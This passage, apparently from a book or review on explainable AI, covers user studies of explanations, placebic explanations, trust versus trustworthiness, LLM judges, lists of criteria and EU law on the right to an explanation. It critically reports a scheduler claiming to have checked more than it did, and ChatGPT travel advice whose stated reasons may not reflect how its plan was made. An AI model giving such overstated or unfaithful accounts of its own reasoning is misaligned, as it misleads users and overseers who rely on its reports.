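A stricter limit, as with language models' self-explanations, is to omit only what would make no difference to the user's decisions. The delivery robot may then leave out the roadworks if the customer only wonders why it avoided the footbridge. But it must mention them if the customer is deciding whether there is time for a shower, because otherwise the customer will expect the robot in 10 minutes instead of 15. The same limit would require the bank to tell Maria about her income as well as her missed payments. This limit protects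 users best, but the system has to know, or guess, what they are deciding.

Explanations also need to make clear what the system hasn't checked. When someone asked the nurse scheduler why Howard didn't have a day shift, the program's search for an alternative exceeded its five-second limit, so it used the best schedule it had found. It still reported that "all possible schedules would violate policies". That may be true, but the program hadn't proved it. The explanation ended with a note that other schedules might break different policies, but it didn't mention that some schedule might break none. "I found no schedule without a violation in five seconds" would have been about as short, and a manager who read it could have let the search run longer.

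Designers can test whether an omission matters by giving one group the short explanation and another the long one, then comparing what the groups decide to do. Winikoff's participants rated their trust in the systems but had nothing to decide, so their answers can't show whether the missing factors would have changed anyone's mind about waiting for the drone.

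## Testing whether the user has understood

A trust rating, like those from Winikoff's participants, doesn't show what an explanation has done for the user. The explanation may have pleased people or made them feel that they understood. It may also have helped them predict the system and correct its mistakes, or rely on it when it was right and not when it was wrong. Researchers often take one of these outcomes as evidence of the others, but a person can like an explanation and feel that they understand the system without being better able to predict it, correct it or judge when to rely on it.

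Nadia, an imaginary safety operator, rides in an automated minibus and can take over the controls. Whenever the bus slows down, a screen shows the reason, such as "pedestrian ahead". Nadia likes these messages and thinks she understands how the bus decides. Her colleague Omar finds them irritating and isn't sure he understands. The bus company shows both of them 20 films of junctions and asks them to predict whether the bus will stop in each one. They then each do 20 runs in a simulator, and the bus makes the right decision in 15 of them.

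| Outcome | Measure | Nadia | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | "I like the messages", from 1 to 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Felt understanding | "I understand how the bus decides", from 1 to 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Prediction | Correct answers about 20 films | 11 | 17 |
| Reliance | When the operator takes over from the bus | Never | In 4 of the 5 runs where the bus is wrong, and 1 of the 15 where it is right |

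Someone guessing would get about ten films right. Nadia goes wrong because she takes an empty screen to mean an empty road, but the screen shows only what the bus has detected. When the bus misses a cyclist, she does nothing. Omar has noticed that the screen rarely shows cyclists after dark, so he watches for them. If the company had used only the questionnaire, it would have concluded that the messages worked for Nadia and failed for Omar.

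A user can also be good at predicting the system but bad at judging when to rely on it, or the reverse. Omar might foresee that the bus won't stop for a cyclist and still react too late, while an operator who can't predict the bus at all will do well by not intervening if the bus is nearly always right.

### Instruments and settings

Questionnaires measure how satisfied users are and how well they feel they understand. Robert Hoffman and colleagues proposed a set of measures for explainable systems in 2018. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes these measures as based on users' own assessments of, for example, their satisfaction, trust and understanding. Users usually rate their agreement with a statement such as "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food". The answers are quick to collect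 and are the right evidence for some purposes. For example, a man who finds his care robot's explanations annoying may switch them off, however much he could have learned from them.

To examine a person's mental model, researchers can ask for a written account of how the system works and compare it with the system. They can also ask the person to predict the system's output. In *forward simulation*, the person predicts the output for a new case. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees a case and its output, then predicts what the output would be if the case were different in some respect. Normalized Simulatability Gain comes from a similar test that uses language models instead of people.

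Measuring reliance requires a task in which people make decisions with the system's help and the researchers know the right answers. Counting correct decisions isn't enough, because Nadia gets 15 runs out of 20 right by doing nothing. Researchers need to count separately how often people follow the system when it is right and when it is wrong.

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed three levels of evaluation in 2017, which differ in who takes part and what they do:

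- *Application-grounded* evaluation puts domain experts to work on the real task, such as operators supervising the minibus on its route.
- *Human-grounded* evaluation uses ordinary people and a simplified task, such as predicting from films whether the bus will stop.
- *Functionally grounded* evaluation uses no people. A program might calculate how long the explanations are, or how closely a simple model matches the original.

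Application-grounded evaluation is the most realistic level and usually the most expensive, but the level doesn't determine which outcome researchers measure. In *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026), three specialists used a display that compares several explanations of the same model on real data. The paper places this evaluation closest to the application-grounded level. The specialists judged the display useful for avoiding too much trust in the model, but a test of reliance would have to show that they rejected more of the model's mistakes when they used it.

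### Felt understanding under examination

People's reports of their own understanding can be unreliable. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked laypeople how well they understood devices such as crossbows, then had them explain how the devices work. People consistently lowered their estimates afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. One suspected cause is that people who can name the main parts of a thing assume they know how the parts work together.

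In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations of a learned model produce the same illusion. Participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests with a model's estimates of each borrower's risk of default, which averaged 32 per cent. Red and blue shading showed how much each detail had raised or lowered the estimate. For example, having three or more dependants might lower it by seven percentage points. Forty people did the study with a moderator and 107 did it alone online. They explored the table, wrote an account of how the model worked, answered eight questions about its predictions, and then saw their results. After each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

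| Stage | Online | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the model's predictions without explanations | 4.33 | (omitted) |
| Explored the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Wrote an account of the model | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Answered the questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Saw their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The explanations raised the online participants' ratings of their own understanding, but after seeing their results they rated it lower than they had before any explanation. They had answered an average of 2.66 questions correctly and the moderated group 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Writing an account significantly lowered ratings only in the moderated group, whose members spent about 11 minutes on it, compared with about seven for the online participants.

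Some of the final fall may reflect disappointment with a low mark on a hard test, since most questions asked people to place a borrower's risk within a fifth of the scale. Everyone saw explanations before taking the test, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations improved prediction. It does show that people's sense of having understood the model was unstable, since a researcher who had stopped after the second stage would have reported that the explanations worked.

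*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, September 2026) reports a larger experiment that looked more closely at what people get wrong. The team first interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Participants generally read an explanation correctly when it contained what they were looking for, but when it didn't, they often made up an answer without noticing. For example, one kind of chart shows how an applicant's score would change if a single detail changed, and some people thought the shape of the curve showed how important that detail was. Nadia makes the same kind of mistake when she treats an empty screen as information about the road.

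Offering the nine participants more explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, didn't reliably correct these mistakes. This weakens the case for giving a short answer and supplying the rest on request, because someone who misreads the short answer may still believe the misreading after getting the rest. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first tells users why the current explanation can't answer their question, then shows one that can.

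Xuan and colleagues tested it with 316 people online. Each participant saw one of two kinds of explanation, along with a short note, the full chatbot, or a version of the chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits but offered no other explanation. Participants then answered ten questions without the chatbot. Four could be answered from the explanation, and for the other six the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The full chatbot made people significantly better at recognising the unanswerable questions, for both kinds of explanation.

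Practice may account for part of this gain. The chatbot groups had to ask at least ten questions and took about 16 minutes, compared with ten minutes for the others. Many of them would already have learned that some questions had no answer. Still, few tests of understanding include questions that an explanation can't answer, and Nadia would probably do badly on such questions.

### Predicting what a model will do

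Hase and Bansal (2020) argue in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that earlier prediction tests had a basic flaw. Some explanations include the model's output or make it obvious, so people who see the explanation of a case can predict its output without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of cases and tested participants on others. In their forward test, participants saw 16 cases with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new ones. They then saw the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted the same new ones again, so any improvement should come from the explanations. In the counterfactual test, participants predicted the output for an altered case, first without an explanation of the original and then with one. Hase and Bansal also chose cases so that the model was wrong as often as it was right. Otherwise participants could have done well by knowing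 the correct answer and assuming that the model would give it.

They collected 2,166 predictions from students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether film reviews were positive, and another predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The explanations came from five methods:

- LIME lists the features that mattered most near the case, with weights.
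- Anchor gives a rule that nearly guarantees the output when it applies.
- The prototype method shows a similar known case.
- The decision boundary method changes the case step by step until the output changes.
- The composite method combines the other four.

Only two results were clearly positive. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from a baseline of about 71 per cent, and the prototype method raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by about 10 points, from a baseline of about 63 per cent. Even these results are uncertain, because Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, counting the same answers once by type of data and once by type of test, and chance alone could be expected to produce about one result that looked significant. The margins of error were also wide, around eight to 13 points, so the experiment may have missed improvements from other methods.

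An accurate explanation may not help users predict what a model will do. In one example, the model rated a review positive, and Anchor's explanation gave a single condition for this, the word "bittersweet". The altered review replaced that word with "teary". The rule covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it gave students no way to tell how the model would rate the altered review, which it rated negative.

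Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. On the income data, the composite explanations scored 5.10, second only to LIME, but improved accuracy by just 0.3 points. Individual ratings were no better a guide, since an increase from 4 to 5 was associated with a change of between -2.6 and +5.3 points in the chance of a correct prediction. Hase and Bansal point out that this doesn't prove that ratings and usefulness are unrelated. But a developer who chose among these methods by students' ratings would have had little reason to expect to pick the most useful one.

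### Making decisions with the system's help

Even if explanations help people predict a system, people may use them differently when making their own decisions. Buçinca and colleagues compared the two situations using pictures of 24 meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients, and was right three-quarters of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, 102 people made the decision themselves, 65 of them with the AI's advice and both kinds of explanation in turn.

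| Measure | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Deciding: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction experiment suggested that people trusted the similar meals more and learned equally well from both. When they had to decide for themselves, they trusted the lists more, and 63 per cent preferred them, but they were worse at catching mistakes with the lists. Each question had only two answers, so anyone who answered wrongly when the advice was wrong had given the same answer as the advice. This happened 52 per cent of the time with the lists and 37 per cent with the similar meals. A second run of both experiments gave the same main results.

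Explanations did improve decisions overall. People were right 46 per cent of the time without the AI, 68 per cent with its advice alone and 74 per cent with advice and explanations. But they would have been right 75 per cent of the time if they had always copied the AI, so on this task the explanations brought them up to about the AI's own level.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the difference between the experiments. People had to study the AI's explanations to predict its decisions, and they favoured the kind that took less thought. When they judged meals themselves, they could ignore the explanation and accept the AI's advice. They may also have found the AI that listed ingredients more competent because its explanations were harder to follow. When 11 people did the decision task in person while thinking aloud, eight preferred the explanations that showed similar meals,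 much as in the prediction experiment. Talking about each decision may have made them think harder about the explanations, so thinking aloud, a common method of observing users, may change the behaviour researchers want to observe.

These participants were online workers with nothing at stake, and the AI's errors were staged, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a minibus. Prediction tests are still useful, because an operator has to anticipate what the bus will do, and these tests measure that directly. But they are a poor substitute for a test of decisions, because they force people to read explanations they might skip at work.

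Developers can also change how they present the advice. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people performed best when they made a preliminary decision before seeing the system's. That could work for a loan officer who has time to deliberate, but an operator in a moving bus rarely has time for a preliminary decision.

### Explanations without information

In a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the request was small, 60 per cent agreed without being given a reason, and 94 per cent agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which anyone at a photocopier could say, 93 per cent agreed.

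In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same idea with a diet app. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people received no explanations, ten received empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten received explanations that included details such as calorie needs and how certain the system was.

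| Response | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Felt that they had understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Each group had ten people, so these figures can only suggest an effect. The app was a mock-up with no algorithm, so even its "real" explanations described a calculation that never took place. This makes the result more worrying, because people who believed those explanations believed something false. Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare explanations with empty ones as well as with none. Without the empty explanations, an experiment can't separate the effect of the information from the effect of being given a reason.

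Bad explanations don't always raise trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to tell winning Eurovision songs from losing ones with an AI's help. Some received plausible explanations that didn't reflect how the AI worked. These people were less likely to follow the AI, and participants tended to rely on their own intuitions. That may be because most people have opinions about songs, but few know how to calculate a diet.

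Poor explanations can also make people trust a good system less than they should. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. People might likewise underestimate a classifier that recognises thistles by their shadows, even if it were nearly always right.

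Even good explanations can make people less willing to follow a system. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* cites an experiment by Kaptein and colleagues in which people who received explanations were less likely to take the system's advice. Kaptein and colleagues thought the explanations might have repeated what people already knew. Whether the lower compliance did any harm depends on how good the advice was, which can't be judged by measuring trust or compliance.

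### Trust and trustworthiness

If explanations can raise trust without informing anyone, it seems wrong to design them to raise trust. In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) argue that developers should aim for trustworthiness first. They start from the common assumption that explanations are a good way to make people trust a system. Some experiments support it, but in others explanations made no difference or lowered trust, as when Kizilcec found that too much information eroded it. Kästner and colleagues give three reasons why an explanation might fail to raise trust: the person may already trust the system completely, the person may be unable to understand the explanation or use it to judge the system, or the explanation may reveal a fault, in which case a fall in trust means that it has worked.

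Kästner and colleagues define a system as trustworthy to a person in a context if and only if:

- (a) the system works properly in that context, and
- (b) the person would be justified in believing this, if they came to believe it.

"Works properly" covers more than the written requirements. A hiring program has to be fair even if its specification doesn't mention fairness. The minibus fails condition (a) after dark, so at night it isn't trustworthy to anyone, whatever Nadia thinks of it. If it works properly by day, it may be trustworthy to Omar but not to a passenger who has no information about it.

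Kästner and colleagues give practical, moral and long-term reasons for putting trustworthiness first. Designers can influence how well a system works and what evidence comes with it, but they have little control over a user's temperament, past experience or friends' opinions. An untrustworthy system also does more harm than a trustworthy one, whether or not people trust it. Their example is a court that uses a racist program to assess defendants. Over time, people are likely to stop trusting a bad system when it fails them, but may come to trust a good one. Explanations can help meet condition (b), because an accurate explanation that people can understand can justify their belief that the system works.

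Other evidence can also meet condition (b). A record of 100,000 kilometres without an accident might justify a passenger's belief better than any account of the bus's decisions. Kästner and colleagues can accept this, since they claim only that explanations help. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) questions the related assumption that explanation comes before trust, arguing that people may also need to trust AI because it is difficult to explain. If so, people will have to judge some systems on other evidence, such as test results, and where that evidence is poor, the case for making the system explainable is stronger.

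The word "justified" raises a more serious problem. Kästner and colleagues use it in an internalist sense, meaning roughly that what a person is aware of justifies their belief. A convincing but false explanation could then justify Nadia's belief that the bus works properly. If the bus did work properly, it would count as trustworthy to her, even though she misunderstood how it worked and couldn't tell when conditions had changed. Kästner and colleagues refer to accurate explanations in their argument, but their definition doesn't require accuracy. Requiring the explanation to be faithful would close this gap.

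Kästner and colleagues describe the link between explanations and trustworthiness as theoretical, because whether a belief would be justified is a question for philosophy. That seems only partly right, since an accurate explanation can't justify the belief of someone who has misunderstood it, and finding out whether people have understood requires an experiment. They leave open how to measure trustworthiness. Tests like those of Buçinca and colleagues can partly answer this, because people with a well-founded view of a system should accept its good advice and reject its bad advice more often than people without one.

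Their argument still works as advice to developers despite these objections. Following it would help anyone who has to answer for the minibus's safety, but not a company that wants customers to trust the bus whatever its faults.

### Language models as judges

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers ask a language model to rate explanations instead. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge explanations from five common methods, including LIME and SHAP. Each prompt described the prediction task, named the method and told the model to play a developer, a data scientist, a manager or a non-technical end user. The model scored eight qualities from 1 to 7, including clarity, faithfulness and actionability (how much an explanation helps someone take the right next step). This produced more than 17,000 sets of ratings.

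The judge generally gave its lowest scores when acting as an end user. It rated explanations highest for clarity, at 5.70 on average, and lowest for actionability, at 2.89. To check the judge, the researchers had 48 people recruited online rate explanations of two models' predictions about one customer of a telephone company. Across four explanations and eight qualities, the average human and machine ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean an identical order.

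This figure probably overstates how well the judge can choose between explanations. It combines all eight qualities, so some of the agreement may arise because people and the judge both rate such explanations higher for clarity than for usefulness. The correlations for single qualities ranged from 1.00 for simplicity and transparency to −0.89 for actionability, where the judge ranked the explanations in nearly the opposite order to people. As the researchers acknowledge, each of these correlations is based on only four explanations. Two random rankings of four items have a 1 in 24 chance of matching exactly.

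A sample prompt suggests how an explanation can seem actionable without being so. A model has predicted that a customer will stay with the telephone company, and the explanation lists changes that would reverse the prediction, such as raising the customer's total charges from $221 to about $8,285. This is little help to a manager who wants to keep the customer, yet the judge rated explanations of this kind the most actionable on average.

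The faithfulness scores deserve even less confidence. The judge saw the explanation, the prediction and the name of the method, but it couldn't examine the model. Differences between methods accounted for about 87 per cent of the variation in these scores. SHAP scored highest and LIME lowest, so the judge may have been rating the methods' reputations. The scores barely correlated (−0.13) with a test that deletes the features an explanation marks as important and measures how much the output changes. They did correlate with how stable an explanation was under small changes to the input, though Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues note that this may only reflect the general difference between SHAP and LIME.

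Ratings also depend on the judge. When the researchers repeated the ratings with other models, GPT-5.4's scores for overall understandability correlated at 0.67 with Claude Opus 4.7's but only 0.18 with Mistral Small 4's. In the study by Vineis and colleagues, another language model missed most of the explanations that people considered poor.

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues propose using such judges to screen large numbers of explanations before people test a selection. That is reasonable for finding explanations that are badly worded or confusing. A newer model's judgments might match people's more closely, but Hase and Bansal found that what people think of an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helps them. Such a judge would probably rate Nadia's messages highly, since they are short, clear and relevant.

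Another way to automate testing is to have a program use the explanation. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, measures how much an explanation helps a predictor predict a model's answers to new yes-or-no questions. These questions differ systematically from the examples, so the predictor can't succeed just by filling in gaps between answers it has seen. This kind of test is closer to what Omar does with the films than to what he writes on the questionnaire. But it can't replace him, because a program processes every explanation it receives, while the people judging meals seem to have skipped the ones that took effort.

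## Lists of criteria in research, standards and law

A test such as *ALMANACS* measures only one quality of an explanation: how well it helps predict what the system will do. Someone who buys, certifies or regulates an autonomous system first has to decide which qualities matter. Researchers have been writing lists of these qualities for more than thirty years. The lists overlap a good deal and differ mostly because their writers had different purposes.

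### Six lists and their purposes

The oldest lists came from people who built programs that gave expert advice. *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) lists nine requirements, including fidelity and the ability to answer follow-up questions. Moore and Paris's program advised programmers to replace one LISP command, SETQ, with another, SETF, because SETF works on more kinds of variable. It added a definition of "generalized variable" when its record of the user suggested they didn't know the term.

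Two years later William Swartout and Johanna Moore published a shorter list in *Explanation in Second Generation Expert Systems*, which *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes as a retrospective on the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. It has five desiderata:

- *Fidelity*: the explanation accurately represents what the system does.
- *Understandability*: users can follow its terms and its level of detail.
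- *Sufficiency*: the system contains enough knowledge to answer the questions users have. MYCIN lacked this when students wanted to know why young children shouldn't take tetracycline.
- *Low construction overhead*: making the system explainable doesn't add much to the work of building it.
- *Efficiency*: explaining doesn't slow the system down.

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), by Robert Hoffman and colleagues, includes a goodness checklist for researchers and domain experts who judge explanations that other people or systems have produced. Its seven yes-or-no items cover whether the explanation helps the rater understand how the tool works, is satisfying, is detailed enough, is complete enough, helps the rater use the tool, and shows how accurate and how trustworthy the tool is. Hoffman and colleagues designed a separate satisfaction scale for the tool's users.

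Phillips and colleagues wrote NIST's four principles as a basis for future measurement and policy. The *explanation* principle requires only that a system supply some evidence or reason, of any quality. *Meaningful* requires that the intended audience understand the explanation, and *explanation accuracy* requires that it be faithful to how the system produced its output. *Knowledge limits* requires that a system operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough. A bird classifier given a photograph of an apple should report that it found no bird. If the photograph shows a blurred bird, it should report that the image is too poor to identify the species.

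Nauta and colleagues, in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), wanted to help researchers choose tests for explanations of learned models. They drew twelve properties from earlier work, all beginning with "co":

- Six concern content. *Correctness* is faithfulness, and *completeness* is how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers. *Consistency* means that identical inputs get identical explanations, and *continuity* that similar inputs get similar ones. *Contrastivity* is the ability to answer questions such as "why not?", and low *covariate complexity* means that the explanation uses concepts people understand.
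- Three concern presentation: *compactness*, *composition* (format and organisation) and *confidence* (whether the explanation includes a measure of certainty).
- Three concern the user: *context* (relevance to the user's needs), *coherence* (agreement with what people already believe) and *controllability* (whether the user can interact with the explanation or correct it).

The scoresheet by Winikoff and colleagues is for choosing between systems or specifying a new one. They wrote it because existing guidance was not detailed enough. The self-assessment list that accompanies the European expert group's ethics guidelines has only two questions on explainability: whether the developers explained the system's decisions to users, and whether they continually survey users to check that users understand those decisions.

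Leue and colleagues wrote their requirements, R0 to R9, for software engineers. R0 requires the system to be explainable, and R1 requires it to have a means of producing explanations. The rest cover understandability (R2), presentation (R3), content (R4), correctness (R5), goodness (R6), timing (R7), scope (R8) and the ability to build models of the user, the context, the system and the explanation (R9). The requirements overlap. R6, for instance, combines correctness with a measurable gain in understanding.

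The table sorts the six lists under four questions. It leaves out NIST's principle of explanation and Leue's R0 and R1, because they only require that an explanation exist or be possible.

| List | Is it true of the system? | Can the user understand it? | Does it serve the purpose? | What does it cost or expose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swartout and Moore (1993) | Fidelity | Understandability | Sufficiency | Construction overhead, efficiency |
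| Hoffman and colleagues (2018) | Nothing | Helps the rater understand the tool | Satisfying, detailed enough, complete enough, actionable, shows how accurate and how trustworthy the tool is | Nothing |
| NIST (2021) | Explanation accuracy | Meaningful | Knowledge limits | Nothing |
| Nauta and colleagues (2022) | Correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity | Covariate complexity, compactness, composition, coherence | Contrastivity, confidence, context, controllability | Nothing |
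| Winikoff and colleagues (2025) | Reliability of explanations and the steps taken to ensure it, access to code, data and developers | Concepts used, customisation, interaction | Types of question answered, how and how well the system works, confidence, scope | Whether people have to produce the answers by hand |
| Leue and colleagues (2026) | Correctness (R5), part of goodness (R6), models (R9) | Understandability (R2), presentation (R3), content (R4), part of goodness (R6) | Timing (R7), scope (R8) | Nothing |

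### Gaps in the lists

The most serious gap is in Hoffman's checklist, which has no item on faithfulness. A rater who had read only the minibus's messages to Nadia could tick most items, including trustworthiness, even though the bus misses cyclists after dark. The checklist is useful for finding vague or unhelpful explanations, provided someone else checks whether the explanations are true.

Swartout and Moore's list has no equivalent of NIST's knowledge limits principle. A program could explain a prescription faithfully and clearly even if it wasn't designed for that kind of patient. The NIST principles don't cover whether the user can act on an explanation. The bank could tell Maria, accurately and clearly, that her score was too low, and she still wouldn't know what to change.

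Nauta and colleagues exclude running time and construction effort, arguing that these don't directly affect the quality of an explanation. That is reasonable for a researcher comparing methods, but it means none of their twelve properties covers timing. An explanation of a car's braking that takes a minute to compute is useless to a passenger who needed it at the crossing. Leue and colleagues do include timing. In one of their imagined cases, a car tells a commuter, Alice, about roadworks before she notices the delay. They have no requirement covering the resources needed to achieve this, or the system's own reliability.

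The scoresheet has no line for whether users understood an explanation. Under its instructions, assessors should consider whether general information about the system suits the people who need it, but the answer is left to their judgement.

None of the six lists includes a criterion about what an explanation discloses. Phillips and colleagues discuss the danger that explanations will expose a company's secrets, but they treat it as a risk to manage rather than a fifth principle. Anyone who uses one of these lists as a specification will have to add a confidentiality requirement.

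Having a list also doesn't mean that researchers will use it. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a method for explaining a model. A third supported the method only with examples that looked convincing. Although 58 per cent measured something, most of these measured just one or two of the twelve properties. Papers that measured only one often chose coherence, which is another name for plausibility. Studies with people appeared in 22 per cent of the papers, and fewer than a quarter of those studies involved experts in the field, so perhaps 16 of the 312 papers tested an explanation on the people most likely to need it.

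### The scoresheet applied to a travel adviser

Winikoff and colleagues filled in their scoresheet for six systems, including ChatGPT as a travel adviser. They asked it to plan trips to Wellington, New Zealand, and explain its choices. They had expected it to do poorly but thought it did quite well, except that they found no information on whether anyone had taken steps to make its explanations match its actual reasons. They concluded that the explanations couldn't be relied on.

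The table goes through the main parts of the sheet, using that verdict and the conversations they published.

| Part of the scoresheet | ChatGPT as a travel adviser |
|---|---|
| Source code, training data, access to developers | Not available to an ordinary customer |
| Reliability of explanations | No information on any steps to ensure it |
| Interaction | Yes: it answers follow-up questions |
| Confidence | It gives no indication of how sure it is of its reasons |
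| Concepts | Mostly features of places, such as distance and scenery |
| "Why?" | It recommended the Wairarapa wine region because it is close, scenic and good for wine, food and history |
| "Why not?" | It left the same region out of a one-day trip without a car because the journey would take too long |
| Contrastive | It chose the cable car over a tour of parliament because the cable car is iconic, scenic, accessible and quick |
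| "What if?" | With only half a day, the user could still take the cable car |
| Producing the answers | Fully automated |

A tick for a type of question doesn't show that the answers are good. When the researchers asked why ChatGPT hadn't recommended a café called Kafe Eis, it praised the café's gelato, atmosphere and location but gave no reason for leaving it out. That reply would still earn the tick for "why not?" questions.

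The instructions for the sheet suggest a way to examine reliability without access to the system. The assessor looks for two situations in which the system behaves differently and checks whether its explanation of one mentions anything absent from the other. In the Wellington conversations, for example, ChatGPT included the wine region in a three-day trip but not in a one-day trip. All five of its headline reasons for including it, such as the scenery and the wine, applied equally to the one-day trip, so they can't explain the difference. The differences between the trips were the time available and the lack of a car. This doesn't prove that the reasons were false, because a human travel agent might also take the three days for granted. But a customer who relied on the answer would have expected the wine region in the shorter plan too.

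This result might be acceptable for a travel agency, because the agency can change a plan the customer dislikes, and the reasons only have to help the customer choose. The agency should still present the reasons as arguments for a visit, not as an account of how the software made the plan.

A regulator would probably prefer another of the six, a service robot that can fetch coffee with sugar. Its planner logs what it did and why, so Winikoff and colleagues consider its explanations reliable, but its developers have to extract them by hand. Accident investigators can wait a week for a developer to do this, but a customer whose coffee hasn't arrived needs an explanation sooner. The sheet therefore has no total score, and before they start, assessors have to establish who needs explanations, for what, and how much risk is acceptable.

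When the sheet was published, only the three people who wrote it had used it. Its entry on reliability may also depend on what developers report about their own work. A buyer could ask for the evidence behind a "high" rating and try the system on a few pairs of situations like the two trips to Wellington.

### European law as a set of criteria

The lists are voluntary, but in the European Union some people have a legal right to an explanation, and the law has its own criteria for what counts as one.

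Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right to information about how organisations use their personal data. Where a decision is fully automated and has legal or similarly significant effects, the right includes "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years lawyers disputed whether this phrase meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual decision.

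The Court of Justice of the European Union answered much of this on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her too great a risk. The agency was accountable for the assessment because the Court had ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it.

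The Court held that the woman was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. The explanation has to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. It based these requirements on people's need to understand a decision in order to contest it.

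These criteria cover three of the four questions in the table of lists. "Actually applied" concerns truth, "intelligible" concerns understanding, and the right to contest supplies the purpose. They are stricter than the ISO draft, under which the bank's letter to Maria counts as a justification. The letter seems unlikely to satisfy the Court, since the program rejected her over missed payments and never applied the income rule that the letter cites.

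The Court's suggestion about different data would also help Maria. The bank would still have rejected her if only her missed payments or only her income had been different, so it would have to tell her about both grounds.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR may not. It applies to an organisation's decisions based on output from a high-risk AI system, even if a person makes the final choice. Annex III lists these systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. If a loan officer had read the program's output and then rejected Maria, the GDPR's rule might not apply, but Article 86 could, provided the program counted as an AI system under the Act.

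| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | At least fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions based on output from most systems listed in Annex III, with such effects, which the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Who must explain | The organisation that controls the use of the personal data | The organisation that uses the AI system |
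| What it must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The role of the AI system in the decision, and the main elements of the decision |
| Trade secrets | An authority or court weighs them against the person's rights | No rule of its own, though other laws can restrict the right |
| Start date | 25 May 2018 | 2 August 2026 in the Act as adopted in 2024 |

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it supplements the GDPR. It requires the explanation to be "clear and meaningful" but has no wording as specific as "actually applied". The bank might argue that it had done enough by telling Maria that the program produced a risk score and that the officer gave the score great weight. This would describe the system's role but not the reasons for the score, which she would need to dispute it.

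In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the EU AI Act's requirements for the systems in Annex III to December 2027 at the latest. The proposal would not change the start date for Article 86, but it would delay the rule that classifies those systems as high-risk. If Article 86 takes effect before that rule, lawyers can argue about whether it covers any decisions.

Even once both rights apply, they won't cover most situations in which people want an explanation. A delivery that arrives ten minutes late has no legal or similarly significant effect, so neither law gives the customer a right to know about the ice on the footbridge. The Act also doesn't specify how engineers should measure an explanation. Leue and colleagues cite an analysis by Walke and others, who found its rules too abstract to yield specific metrics. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of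 Explainability*, which studied the Commission's original 2021 proposal, reached the compatible conclusion that tests with people are awkward tools for compliance because they are often expensive and hard to reproduce.

### Conflicts between criteria

A designer who tries to satisfy a whole list will find that some of its entries pull against each other.

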